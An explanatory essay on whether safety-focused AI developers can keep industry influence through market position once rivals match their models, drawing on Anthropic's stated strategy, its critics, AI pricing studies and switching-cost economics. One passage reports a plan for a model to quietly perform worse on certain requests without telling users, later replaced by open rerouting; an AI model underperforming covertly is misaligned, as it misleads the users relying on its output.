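# Can safety-focused AI developers keep influence through market position without a capability lead?

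## What is the question, and why might a capability lead matter?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them. The most capable models at any given time are called the frontier. Some of these companies also warn that AI could cause catastrophes, and say they will give up some speed or revenue to make that less likely. Here, a "safety-focused developer" means a company that says this, though critics dispute whether any of them deserves the name.

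Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most explicit reason for a company to build a technology it fears. Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behavior it wants from Claude. They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. They add that Claude's commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over public policy and industry norms. (A norm is a practice that people expect companies to follow, whether because of custom, contract or law.) What happens to that influence if rivals' models become just as good?

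### From a better model to influence

The oldest part of the argument, made in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that safety research needs the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Paid access to a rival's model would not be enough, because researchers need a model in house to study its inner workings and experiment with its training. For these purposes, a developer needs a model about as good as its rivals', not a better one. Anthropic's early conduct fits this view. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

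Influence over other companies takes more steps. A frontier model brings in revenue, which pays for computing and staff. It also attracts researchers who want to work on the best systems, as well as attention from journalists and officials. This gives rivals a reason to copy the company's practices and lawmakers a reason to listen to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the effect on rivals as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes and market-like pressures push them to match its conduct. His main example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect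 with customers and the media.

The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei gives no figures and calls the practice only "X", so the claim rests on the word of an interested party. Recruits who pass on the message are also doing what their new employer asked, so their doing it is weaker evidence of why they chose the job, and some may have chosen it because of the model.

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but he adds in a footnote that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that does not lead. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, he put the point differently, calling these forces "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Calvin had accused Anthropic of saying, more bluntly, that "you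 can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that matter better.

These statements differ because several companies can be at the frontier at once, but only one can lead. If every rival caught up, Anthropic would still meet the condition in its constitution, but according to the remark about second place, no company could "do safety". Amodei's footnote falls between these two positions, and he does not say how much force a company loses when it loses the lead.

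How much influence a safety-focused developer would lose without a capability lead matters because leading has risks. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and Amodei now writes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If market position could provide the same influence as a better model, the developer could push the frontier less hard. If only a lead will do, it has to keep racing in order to argue for caution. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) criticizes this bet. It argues that leaders of AI companies excuse themselves by saying they can race more safely than the competition, yet anyone who sets out to build superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it a race. On that view, a careful company has not justified itself if it doesn't change anyone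 else's behavior.

### What is left when rivals draw level

A developer has a capability lead when its model is clearly better than any rival's. The lead is usually measured in months until a rival matches the model, and it may be short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it would want to stop and use that time for safety research. CA23 also grants that commercial success is extremely useful for policy influence, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

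When capability leads shrink towards nothing, AI models are commoditized, meaning they become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, presents the pessimistic case. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models. Other companies, mostly in China, train open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on those models' outputs and offer something nearly as good for free. Profits now go instead to the makers of scarce computing hardware and, on this argument, will in the long run go to whichever company deals directly with the user.

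A company in such a market can still have a market position, meaning a hold on customers, sales channels, inputs or reputation apart from the quality of its current model. This differs from market share, which is a company's fraction of sales. A company can have a large share but little market power, which is the ability to set prices or terms that buyers would refuse if they could easily go elsewhere. When investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, Fortune reported that by some metrics it had passed OpenAI and Google in use by businesses. That is evidence of market share, but it does not show that those businesses would accept a rule they disliked. Pricing gives some reason to doubt that they would. Stratechery cites an estimate that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of use of Claude, and $14,000 worth of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding product. Companies that discount so steeply are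 competing hard for users and their data, and have not yet secured either.

Market share often gives a supplier power because of switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in changing suppliers. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has urged businesses to build their AI systems so that they can replace a general-purpose model without losing the expertise they have accumulated around it. Model developers have the opposite interest, because customers find it harder to leave when more of their work happens inside the developers' own products, such as Claude or Codex.

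### How a company can shape norms

A company with market power over customers still needs a channel for turning it into influence over the industry, and there are five main ones.

A developer's most direct means of influence is its terms of use, which every user accepts. Anthropic's have been contentious. The US Department of War wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, while the company wanted tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would become less effective, without telling the user, on requests aimed at building frontier language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After objections, it switched to openly sending those requests to an older model, as Stratechery recounts. These terms bind only people who keep using the product. If an equally good model is available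 without them, the users who most dislike the restrictions can leave, and they may be the ones the restrictions were meant for.

Rivals may also copy a practice they never agreed to adopt. Anthropic points out in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have all adopted approaches similar to its own safety framework, a set of published rules that link dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. Similarity alone does not establish who influenced whom, or whether the quality of any developer's model had much to do with it.

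A developer can influence particular suppliers and customers by making a security standard or a rule about data a condition of their contracts. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all usage data for 30 days, which it said was to catch attempts to get around its safeguards. It applied this even to business plans under which it had promised to keep none. Whether large customers accept such a change or leave is a fair measure of the company's market power.

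Companies adopt technical standards to be compatible with one another or to satisfy a common test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry together set standards for the independent evaluators who would review developers' risk reports. Whoever writes such a standard influences the work of companies that may never buy anything from them.

Finally, developers can lobby for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and has circulated a draft federal bill. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, is suspicious of this record because the company opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and then backed one that Lansing considers far weaker. Lansing also quotes the company's warning to investors that there is "no assurance" policymakers will adopt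 the approaches it supports.

### Three positions

People who accept all of the above can still disagree about what gives the channels their force.

One position is that influence requires a capability lead, because customers accept unwelcome terms when they cannot get the same product elsewhere, rivals copy the company that is beating them, and officials contact the firm whose model worries them most. Amodei leans toward this view in his reply to Calvin. But leads are brief and norms take time to spread, so a company whose advantage runs out in weeks would have to regain the lead repeatedly while the norm took hold.

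Others would answer that market position can be enough. A business that has built its daily work around one supplier's tools will not leave as soon as a rival catches up, and a company with large revenue can pay for lobbyists, researchers and lawsuits whether or not its model is the best. CA23's concession about policy influence concerns commercial success, not a capability lead. But keeping its own customers may not help a developer change how anyone else behaves, because rivals can serve the rest of the market on looser terms.

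Sceptics argue that neither market position nor a capability lead gives lasting influence without law, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In its case for transparency rules, Anthropic argued that a legal requirement would stop developers from withdrawing disclosures that are now voluntary. It has since loosened one of its own voluntary commitments. The third version of its safety framework dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, a change that Amodei defended as necessary flexibility in his reply to Calvin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also concedes that some of the coordination he wants between companies is legally difficult and will require government support, and his November essay outlines legislation. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord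 on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its commitments are voluntary, so the accord can show whether a norm holds without a law behind it.

The sceptical position does not rule out the other two, however. Somebody has to persuade a legislature, and a capability lead or a strong market position might get a company heard. The disagreement is then about whether private influence can substitute for law or is a way to get laws passed.

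### Three tests for a source of power

Switching costs, sales channels, computing capacity, developer tools and reputation could each substitute for a capability lead. Three questions apply to each of these factors, whether the developer is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

- Does it survive when models are equally good? Admiration for the top-scoring model does not. A customer's investment in one supplier's tools might.
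- Can a safety-focused developer own it? Computing capacity will matter however alike models become, but Anthropic gets much of its supply from Amazon, which is also one of its investors. Power of that sort may belong to the supplier.
- Does it change what others do? Loyal customers can make a company rich while every rival carries on as before.

A source of power has to pass all three tests to replace a lead. The last is the hardest to check, because we have to estimate what rivals and governments would have done anyway.

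### Why the label is in dispute

The third question also depends on which changes count as safety. Anthropic's formal claim rests on its legal structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. These arrangements give certain people the power to put safety before profit but do not require them to use it.

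In the exchange that Mowshowitz summarizes, Calvin and Amodei dispute the company's conduct. Calvin lists $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakened safety framework, and a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei answers with choices that cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, a delayed model release and support for export controls. He regards the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still do less than the situation requires.

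Other critics focus on motive. Stratechery accepts that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety, but finds their sincerity worrying because every policy they justify on safety grounds also suits the business. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking public favor and the chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also losing allies in the safety movement that helped build it.

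We can measure a company's power over others without knowing whether that power improves safety. If rivals adopt a rule because Anthropic pressed for it, but the rule mainly protects Anthropic's sales, Anthropic has influenced them without making anyone safer.

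## Has frontier capability become a commodity?

Stratechery's pessimistic case assumes that AI models are becoming commodities, and some writers think they already have. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models have reached frontier performance and the cost of running a model is approaching zero, so the ability to train large models no longer protects a company from competition.

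This argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, that rivals reach the frontier soon after the leader, and that buyers treat models of equal ability as interchangeable. A product can become cheaper every year while one company keeps making the best version. Rivals can also match the leader without taking its customers. Falling prices alone therefore do little harm to a developer that wants influence. It loses its customers only if rivals catch up and buyers then choose the cheapest model.

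### The price of a fixed level of ability

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies the market in which businesses connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. It uses prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, and Microsoft's records of how individual companies used models on its Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. It compares models using the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks (standard tests) of reasoning, science, coding and similar skills.

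Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.

The researchers tracked the cheapest model that reached each level of the index. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. For comparison, deregulation in the 1990s took 15 years to cut the price of a long-distance phone call by 90%. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report the result in the shorter version they published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. They attribute the fall to model designs that need less computation, better hardware and software for running models, and competition, in a passage that the blogger asator reprints in *LLMs werden radikal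 billiger*.

Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. Throughout 2025, the average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. These prices are list prices, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses records of actual spending on OpenRouter, cautions that they may differ from what customers paid.

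In 2025, developers of closed models, whose trained parameters stay private, rarely changed prices after launch. In an average week, 1.8% of closed-model prices changed, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. OpenAI broke with this pattern on July 30, 2026, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20% (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Luna then cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*. In September, the company launched a better version, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, 2026). The input price of OpenAI's cheapest tier had fallen by 90% in under three months.

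OpenAI credits more efficient software for both rounds of cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that the July cut came three weeks after launch, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Both explanations may be right, but the size of the cuts suggests that competition is strongest at the bottom of the range. In July, OpenAI gave customers of Sol, then its best model, more speed but no price cut. It halved Sol's price in September, from $4 to $2 for input, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), after the more capable Astra had replaced Sol as its best model. This evidence is only suggestive, because efficiency gains might also have been larger for the smaller models.

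### How soon rivals catch up

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the Intelligence Index for roughly a year. Demirer and colleagues show that since April 2024 the lead has changed hands more often, and usually by smaller margins.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, identified the best closed model in each week and counted the weeks until an open-weight model scored at least as well. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average wait was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. The trend was similar on tests of coding and conversation. Part of the decline may come from the tests, because GPQA has a maximum score and two models near it will score alike even if one is much better at harder work.

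By July 2026 the gap was small on broader tests too. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares its price with those of its rivals:

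| Model (July 2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of running the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

The last column better measures the cost of getting work done. Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to finish the same tests, so it was 70% cheaper than Fable 5 per token but only 57% cheaper per task. It also ran at less than half the speed. Moonshot AI temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded what it could serve.

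Investors seem to have expected the release to hurt companies that sell little besides a near-frontier model. Around the release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while thinly traded futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets during those days.

Developers of closed models also catch up with one another. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Sol came within 1.1 percentage points of Fable 5's best score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but if this one is representative, a mid-priced competitor had come close to Fable 5 on that kind of work about three months after Fable 5's release.

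Coding ability was relatively easy for open-weight developers to copy because so much code is public. Other fields may be harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts large gaps in areas such as law and health care, where the useful training data is not on the public web.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

All of these lags are between publicly available models, but developers finish models before they release them. Sometimes they hold a model back for months, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, or give it only to selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Demirer and colleagues found a milder case in their data, in which OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name Optimus Alpha before announcing it.

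Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a rival finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The public gap is three months, but the company's actual lead was seven. If only the rival delays its release, the public gap overstates the lead.

Which gap matters depends on the kind of influence. The gap between public models is the right measure of commercial pressure, because customers can buy only what is on sale. But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research or demonstrate it to officials, and competitors cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot access. A developer whose public models look ordinary might therefore still have a lead that matters for safety research or policy. Such a lead is easy to exaggerate because outsiders have little means of checking it.

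### Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

On OpenRouter, prices for models with the same benchmark score differed by up to a hundredfold. If buyers cared only about benchmark scores and price, these models would cost about the same. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models were almost 90% cheaper than closed ones, even after adjusting for benchmark score, maximum input length and whether a model can reason step by step.

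Most customers nevertheless paid for closed models. The working paper's introduction says the open-weight share of tokens was consistently below 30%, but its weekly figures rise from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then return to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue, who used the same marketplace, found an average of 21% between May and September. The two papers evidently used different counting methods that summer, but both found that closed models processed most of the tokens.

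Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching from closed models to open-weight ones. Over 14 weeks in the summer of 2025, they looked for closed models that an open-weight model beat on both score and price. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and cost about a tenth as much, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. They calculated that if customers had moved all their use of each such closed model to a better and cheaper open-weight one, spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how the replacement was chosen. Their middle figure was 70.6%, or $24.8 billion of a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025.

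The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure. OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market, and other plausible assumptions gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The calculation also holds prices constant, but companies that run open-weight models might have charged more if demand had multiplied. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

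The missing savings have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a safety-focused developer. If the benchmarks are accurate, customers stay with their suppliers for reasons other than capability, and a developer could keep that advantage after losing its lead. If the benchmarks miss things that customers care about, such as reliability, the closed models really were better and their developers still depended on a capability lead. Nagle and Yue list both kinds of explanation and say they cannot separate them.

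Customers have since moved a great deal of work to open-weight models, which accounted for 69% of tokens on OpenRouter by June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz. The "below 30%" figure cited as a sign of loyalty to closed models is therefore out of date. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that open-weight models earned only about 15% of the money on OpenRouter, so their share of tokens overstated their economic weight roughly threefold. Customers seem to have sent their bulk work to open-weight models and kept paying for closed ones where the work was worth more.

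### What happens when a price changes or a new model arrives

Economists usually test whether products are interchangeable by looking at how buyers respond to price. Price elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For two identical products, it should be very large, because a seller who slightly undercuts the other takes most of the business.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from 32,539 daily observations of companies that host open-weight models. They compared hosts offering the same model on the same day, and controlled for each host's usual popularity, its speed and the length of text it accepts. The elasticity was 1.11, so a host that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens and earned almost the same revenue.

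That is a weak response for products with identical parameters. It may even overstate how much customers care about price, since OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. One reason for the weak response may be that the quality of service varies between hosts of the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found material differences in speed, compatibility and error handling.

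The estimate compares hosts of a single model, so it cannot show whether Claude's customers would leave for a cheaper GPT model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, compares different models. It found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that developers of closed models keep pricing power for important work. But better models tend to cost more, and their quality attracts users despite the price, so the comparison cannot show how many customers a developer would lose by raising its price.

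In Microsoft's records, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Among those that used at least two models in June 2025, most put over 90% of their use on one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were trying out the other models rather than relying on them. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it appears, because a company that always buys the best model and switches every few months would also have over 90% of its use on one model in any given month. OpenAI also supplied most of what companies used on Azure, so many second models probably came from the same supplier as the first. The 2026 journal version uses only OpenRouter data and reports four main findings instead of six, with neither the elasticity nor the result about companies using several models among them.

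New releases show more directly which models customers give up. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely fell. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which some coding applications offered free, gained a huge share within a week without visibly slowing its main rivals. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that older models kept many of their users, which surprised the researchers because changing models is so easy on the marketplace they studied.

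This seems to conflict with how fast the rankings change. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its tokens, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Both findings make sense if the market was growing so quickly that new work went to new models while much of the existing work stayed where it was. But the release studies cover only 20 days on either side of each launch, so they would miss a company that switched after testing a rival for three months.

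### Which tasks are commodities

Whether frontier capability has become a commodity depends on the task. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average index score of 0.51. The average for translation was 0.32, less than half the score of the best model available, and translation customers paid about $0.17 per million input tokens. For translation, routine summarizing and extracting facts from documents, customers can choose among many models that are good enough, and OpenAI's price cuts to Luna show how little a developer can now charge. These tasks are commodities in the sense that greater ability no longer earns a higher price, but they don't necessarily have many sellers. Translation was the most concentrated category on OpenRouter, with one developer supplying most of it.

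Frontier capability is not yet a commodity for hard programming and long autonomous projects. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5, a hundred times what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Luna two months later. Stratechery describes steep discounts that reduce this premium for many subscribers. Even so, closed models received most of the spending on OpenRouter, while open-weight models handled most of the volume. Interconnects also describes closed developers as making their money from the top end of knowledge work.

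The evidence on law is less clear. Legal users on OpenRouter paid even less than translators, about $0.16 per million tokens, although Interconnects expects open-weight models to struggle in law. OpenRouter serves many start-ups and probably handles little of what large law firms buy, so its low price is better evidence about simple legal tasks than about difficult ones.

Work that needs a leading model can soon be done for less elsewhere. If OpenAI's DeepSWE result is a fair guide, software work that required Anthropic's most expensive model in June cost about a fifth as much from a competitor by September. Translation customers already have cheaper alternatives, so a developer that imposed an unpopular rule on them would be relying on their reluctance to switch. Customers with the hardest programming tasks have fewer alternatives, but this result suggests that a better model may keep them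 for only a few months.

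## Why do buyers stay with a supplier whose product is no better?

When two companies sell identical products and buyers can move freely between them, competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. A seller that charges slightly more or adds an unwelcome condition loses its customers. AI developers with equally good models would be in this position unless something other than the model kept customers from leaving.

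Economists have two main explanations for why customers stay with a supplier whose product is no better. Switching may cost them more than it would save, or the supplier may own something else they need. Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software over the internet, is a good test of both because regulators have studied it closely.

### What a switching cost is worth

Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) traced switching costs to the trouble of changing accounts, the time it takes to learn a new product, and contracts that reward customers for staying. Any of these lets a supplier charge more than an equally good rival.

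Suppose a rival offers to do a company's work for $1 million a year, switching would cost $500,000, and the company plans three years ahead. If we ignore discounting (the lower weight people give to later costs), the company would spend $3.5 million over the three years if it switched. The current supplier can therefore charge up to about $1.17 million a year, or 17% more than its rival, before switching would save the company money. The limit would be 50% if the company planned only one year ahead, and 10% if it planned five years ahead.

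The supplier can use this room to charge more or to impose terms the customer would otherwise refuse. If a developer's safety rule costs the customer $100,000 a year in extra work, the developer can charge only about 7% more than its rival. If the rule costs more than $167,000 a year, the customer will switch even if the two prices are equal.

Customers become valuable once they are attached to a supplier, so suppliers compete hard to attract them. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer's 2007 survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, describes the result as bargains followed by rip-offs. The early losses can cancel out the later profits, so a company may have power over its customers without having earned much from them. The steep discounts on Claude and Codex subscriptions look like the bargain stage, though a company may also discount because it has no hold on its customers and never will.

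### Why growth dilutes loyalty

A supplier can keep nearly all its customers and still lose market share. For example, a supplier might have 40% of a market and three equally attractive rivals. Each year every supplier loses 1% of its customers, and the four split those customers and all newcomers equally.

If the market starts at 100 units and grows by 20% a year, the supplier still has 39.6 of its original 40 units after one year. Another 21 units are unattached, 20 from growth and 1 from buyers leaving their suppliers, and the supplier wins a quarter of them. That gives it 44.85 units in a market of 120, or 37%. After three years it has 33%.

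If the market triples every year instead, the supplier's share falls to 30% after one year and 26% after three. By then its sales have grown about seventeenfold and it has lost hardly any customers, but its original customers make up less than 2% of the market.

These figures assume that all growth comes from new customers. If existing customers also need more each year and buy the extra from their current supplier, its share falls more slowly:

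| Source of growth | Share after three years, market grows 20% a year | Share after three years, market triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| New customers only | 33% | 26% |
| Half new, half existing customers | 36% | 29% |
| Existing customers only | 40% | 40% |

However, an existing customer can leave its old systems with its current supplier and build the next one with another, so its new work is as open to competition as a new customer's.

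In a growing market, a supplier also loses share when it uses its power to charge more. Suppose it charges everyone the full 17% premium. Its existing customers stay, but newcomers have no switching cost and choose a rival. After three years, its share falls to 22% if the market grows by 20% a year, and to just over 1% if the market triples each year. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as a choice between harvesting old customers and investing in new ones.

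Suppliers can partly avoid the choice by offering newcomers a discount. Safety rules are harder to vary, since a developer can't sensibly exempt new customers from a ban on dangerous uses. It would have to lower their price enough to make up for the rule, and so bear the cost of the rule itself.

### Owning what the product needs

David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that copy it because a product also needs complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service. When rivals can easily copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that are hard to copy or hire.

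One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complex machine, and EMI had little experience of providing either. General Electric already sold medical equipment to hospitals and could provide both. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

Rivals have been matching leading AI models within months, so these models seem at least as easy to copy as scanners. On Teece's argument, their developer needs to own something else that customers want, or to have secured it on good terms before rivals catch up. Unlike switching costs, these complementary assets can also attract customers who have not yet chosen a supplier, which matters most in a fast-growing market.

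### Know-how as a switching cost

Buyers may stay with an AI supplier because they have learned to use its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a mathematical version of this, in which a developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that adapts the model into a product for its own users. A second developer later offers an equally capable model. By then the deployer knows how the first model behaves, where it fails and how to test it, which makes further work with that model cheaper.

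Let Q be how much the deployer used the first model, and k how much each unit of use lowers its later costs. This experience divides the cost of adapting the first developer's next model by 1 + kQ. But the deployer can reuse some of what the first developer has published, such as tools and technical details, with the rival's model. This divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η, where η measures the first developer's openness. If the two developers charge the same price and are otherwise equally open, the deployer stays with the first when kQ is at least η.

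The first developer can affect this comparison through its early price and its openness, and its best strategy depends on k:

- When experience matters little, it charges a high price, publishes everything and lets the deployer leave later.
- When experience matters more, it keeps the high price but publishes less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt.
- When experience matters a great deal, it cuts the price. The deployer then uses the model so much that it stays even though the developer publishes more.

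In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, with k set at 0.2, the deployer uses the model about two and a half times as much at the low price as at the high price. The developer can then be about two and a half times as open without losing the deployer. Developers therefore have a reason to charge low prices early on, even if they expect their capability lead to disappear.

The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that loyal customers give a developer much power. Xu and colleagues limit k to a range in which the first developer can keep the deployer only by matching the rival's low price. Since the developer can't charge extra, it would also have little room to impose unwelcome rules, by the reasoning of the 17% example. A larger k would give it more room.

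Customers may also be harder to lock in than Xu and colleagues' model implies. They assume that the deployer considers only its current profit when deciding how much to use the AI model. A company that looked ahead could demand a discount before becoming dependent, or pay to keep its prompts and tests portable. In an extension where some experience carries over to the rival's product, the first developer has a harder time keeping the deployer.

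The paper does not measure k. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing teams with different amounts of experience with one developer's model as they adapt it to new tasks, which would show how much that experience is worth.

### What happened in cloud computing

*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that less than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

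The CMA estimated that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure (processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area combined in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. Worldwide, AWS has about 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google 14% (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*).

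A low switching rate does not prove that customers are trapped. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, some large customers said they had never considered switching because they were satisfied or had only recently moved to the cloud. Profits are better evidence of market power. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, so cheap early deals had not used up all their later profits. But it attributed their power mainly to concentration and the cost of building data centers, and found that barriers to switching added to it. Nobody has worked out how much each factor contributes to the profits.

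Market shares suggest that loyalty only partly explains the results in cloud infrastructure. In a market that grows 30% a year, consider a supplier that starts with a 40% share, loses 1% of its customers annually and splits new customers equally with three rivals. Its share would fall to about 30% after four years. AWS lost share after 2020, but Microsoft gained. Loyal customers can slow a decline but can't by themselves produce a gain, so Microsoft must have won a disproportionately large share of new business or had customers whose needs grew unusually fast.

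One likely reason is that Microsoft owns complementary assets, such as the Windows Server and SQL Server software that many businesses depend on. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for such products than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. Customers used certain Microsoft products much more on Azure than on rival clouds, and the CMA concluded that licensing was at least partly responsible. Microsoft's strength in business software thus helped it win cloud customers.

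### Which costs keep cloud customers in place

Early debate about cloud switching focused on egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems. The CMA considered them an important barrier, especially for smaller customers and those storing a lot of data. Hogg and Bulla (2026) disagree in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, citing a report for the European Commission which found that the one-time cost of transferring data was less than 1% of a year's cloud spending.

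If that figure is typical, egress fees do little to explain why customers stay. For a customer planning three years ahead, a cost of 1% of one year's bill lets the supplier charge only about a third of 1% more than a rival. The bigger costs are reworking applications, running two systems during the move and paying twice for software licenses. When the CMA asked customers, they cited technical problems more often than fees, and one said egress fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill.

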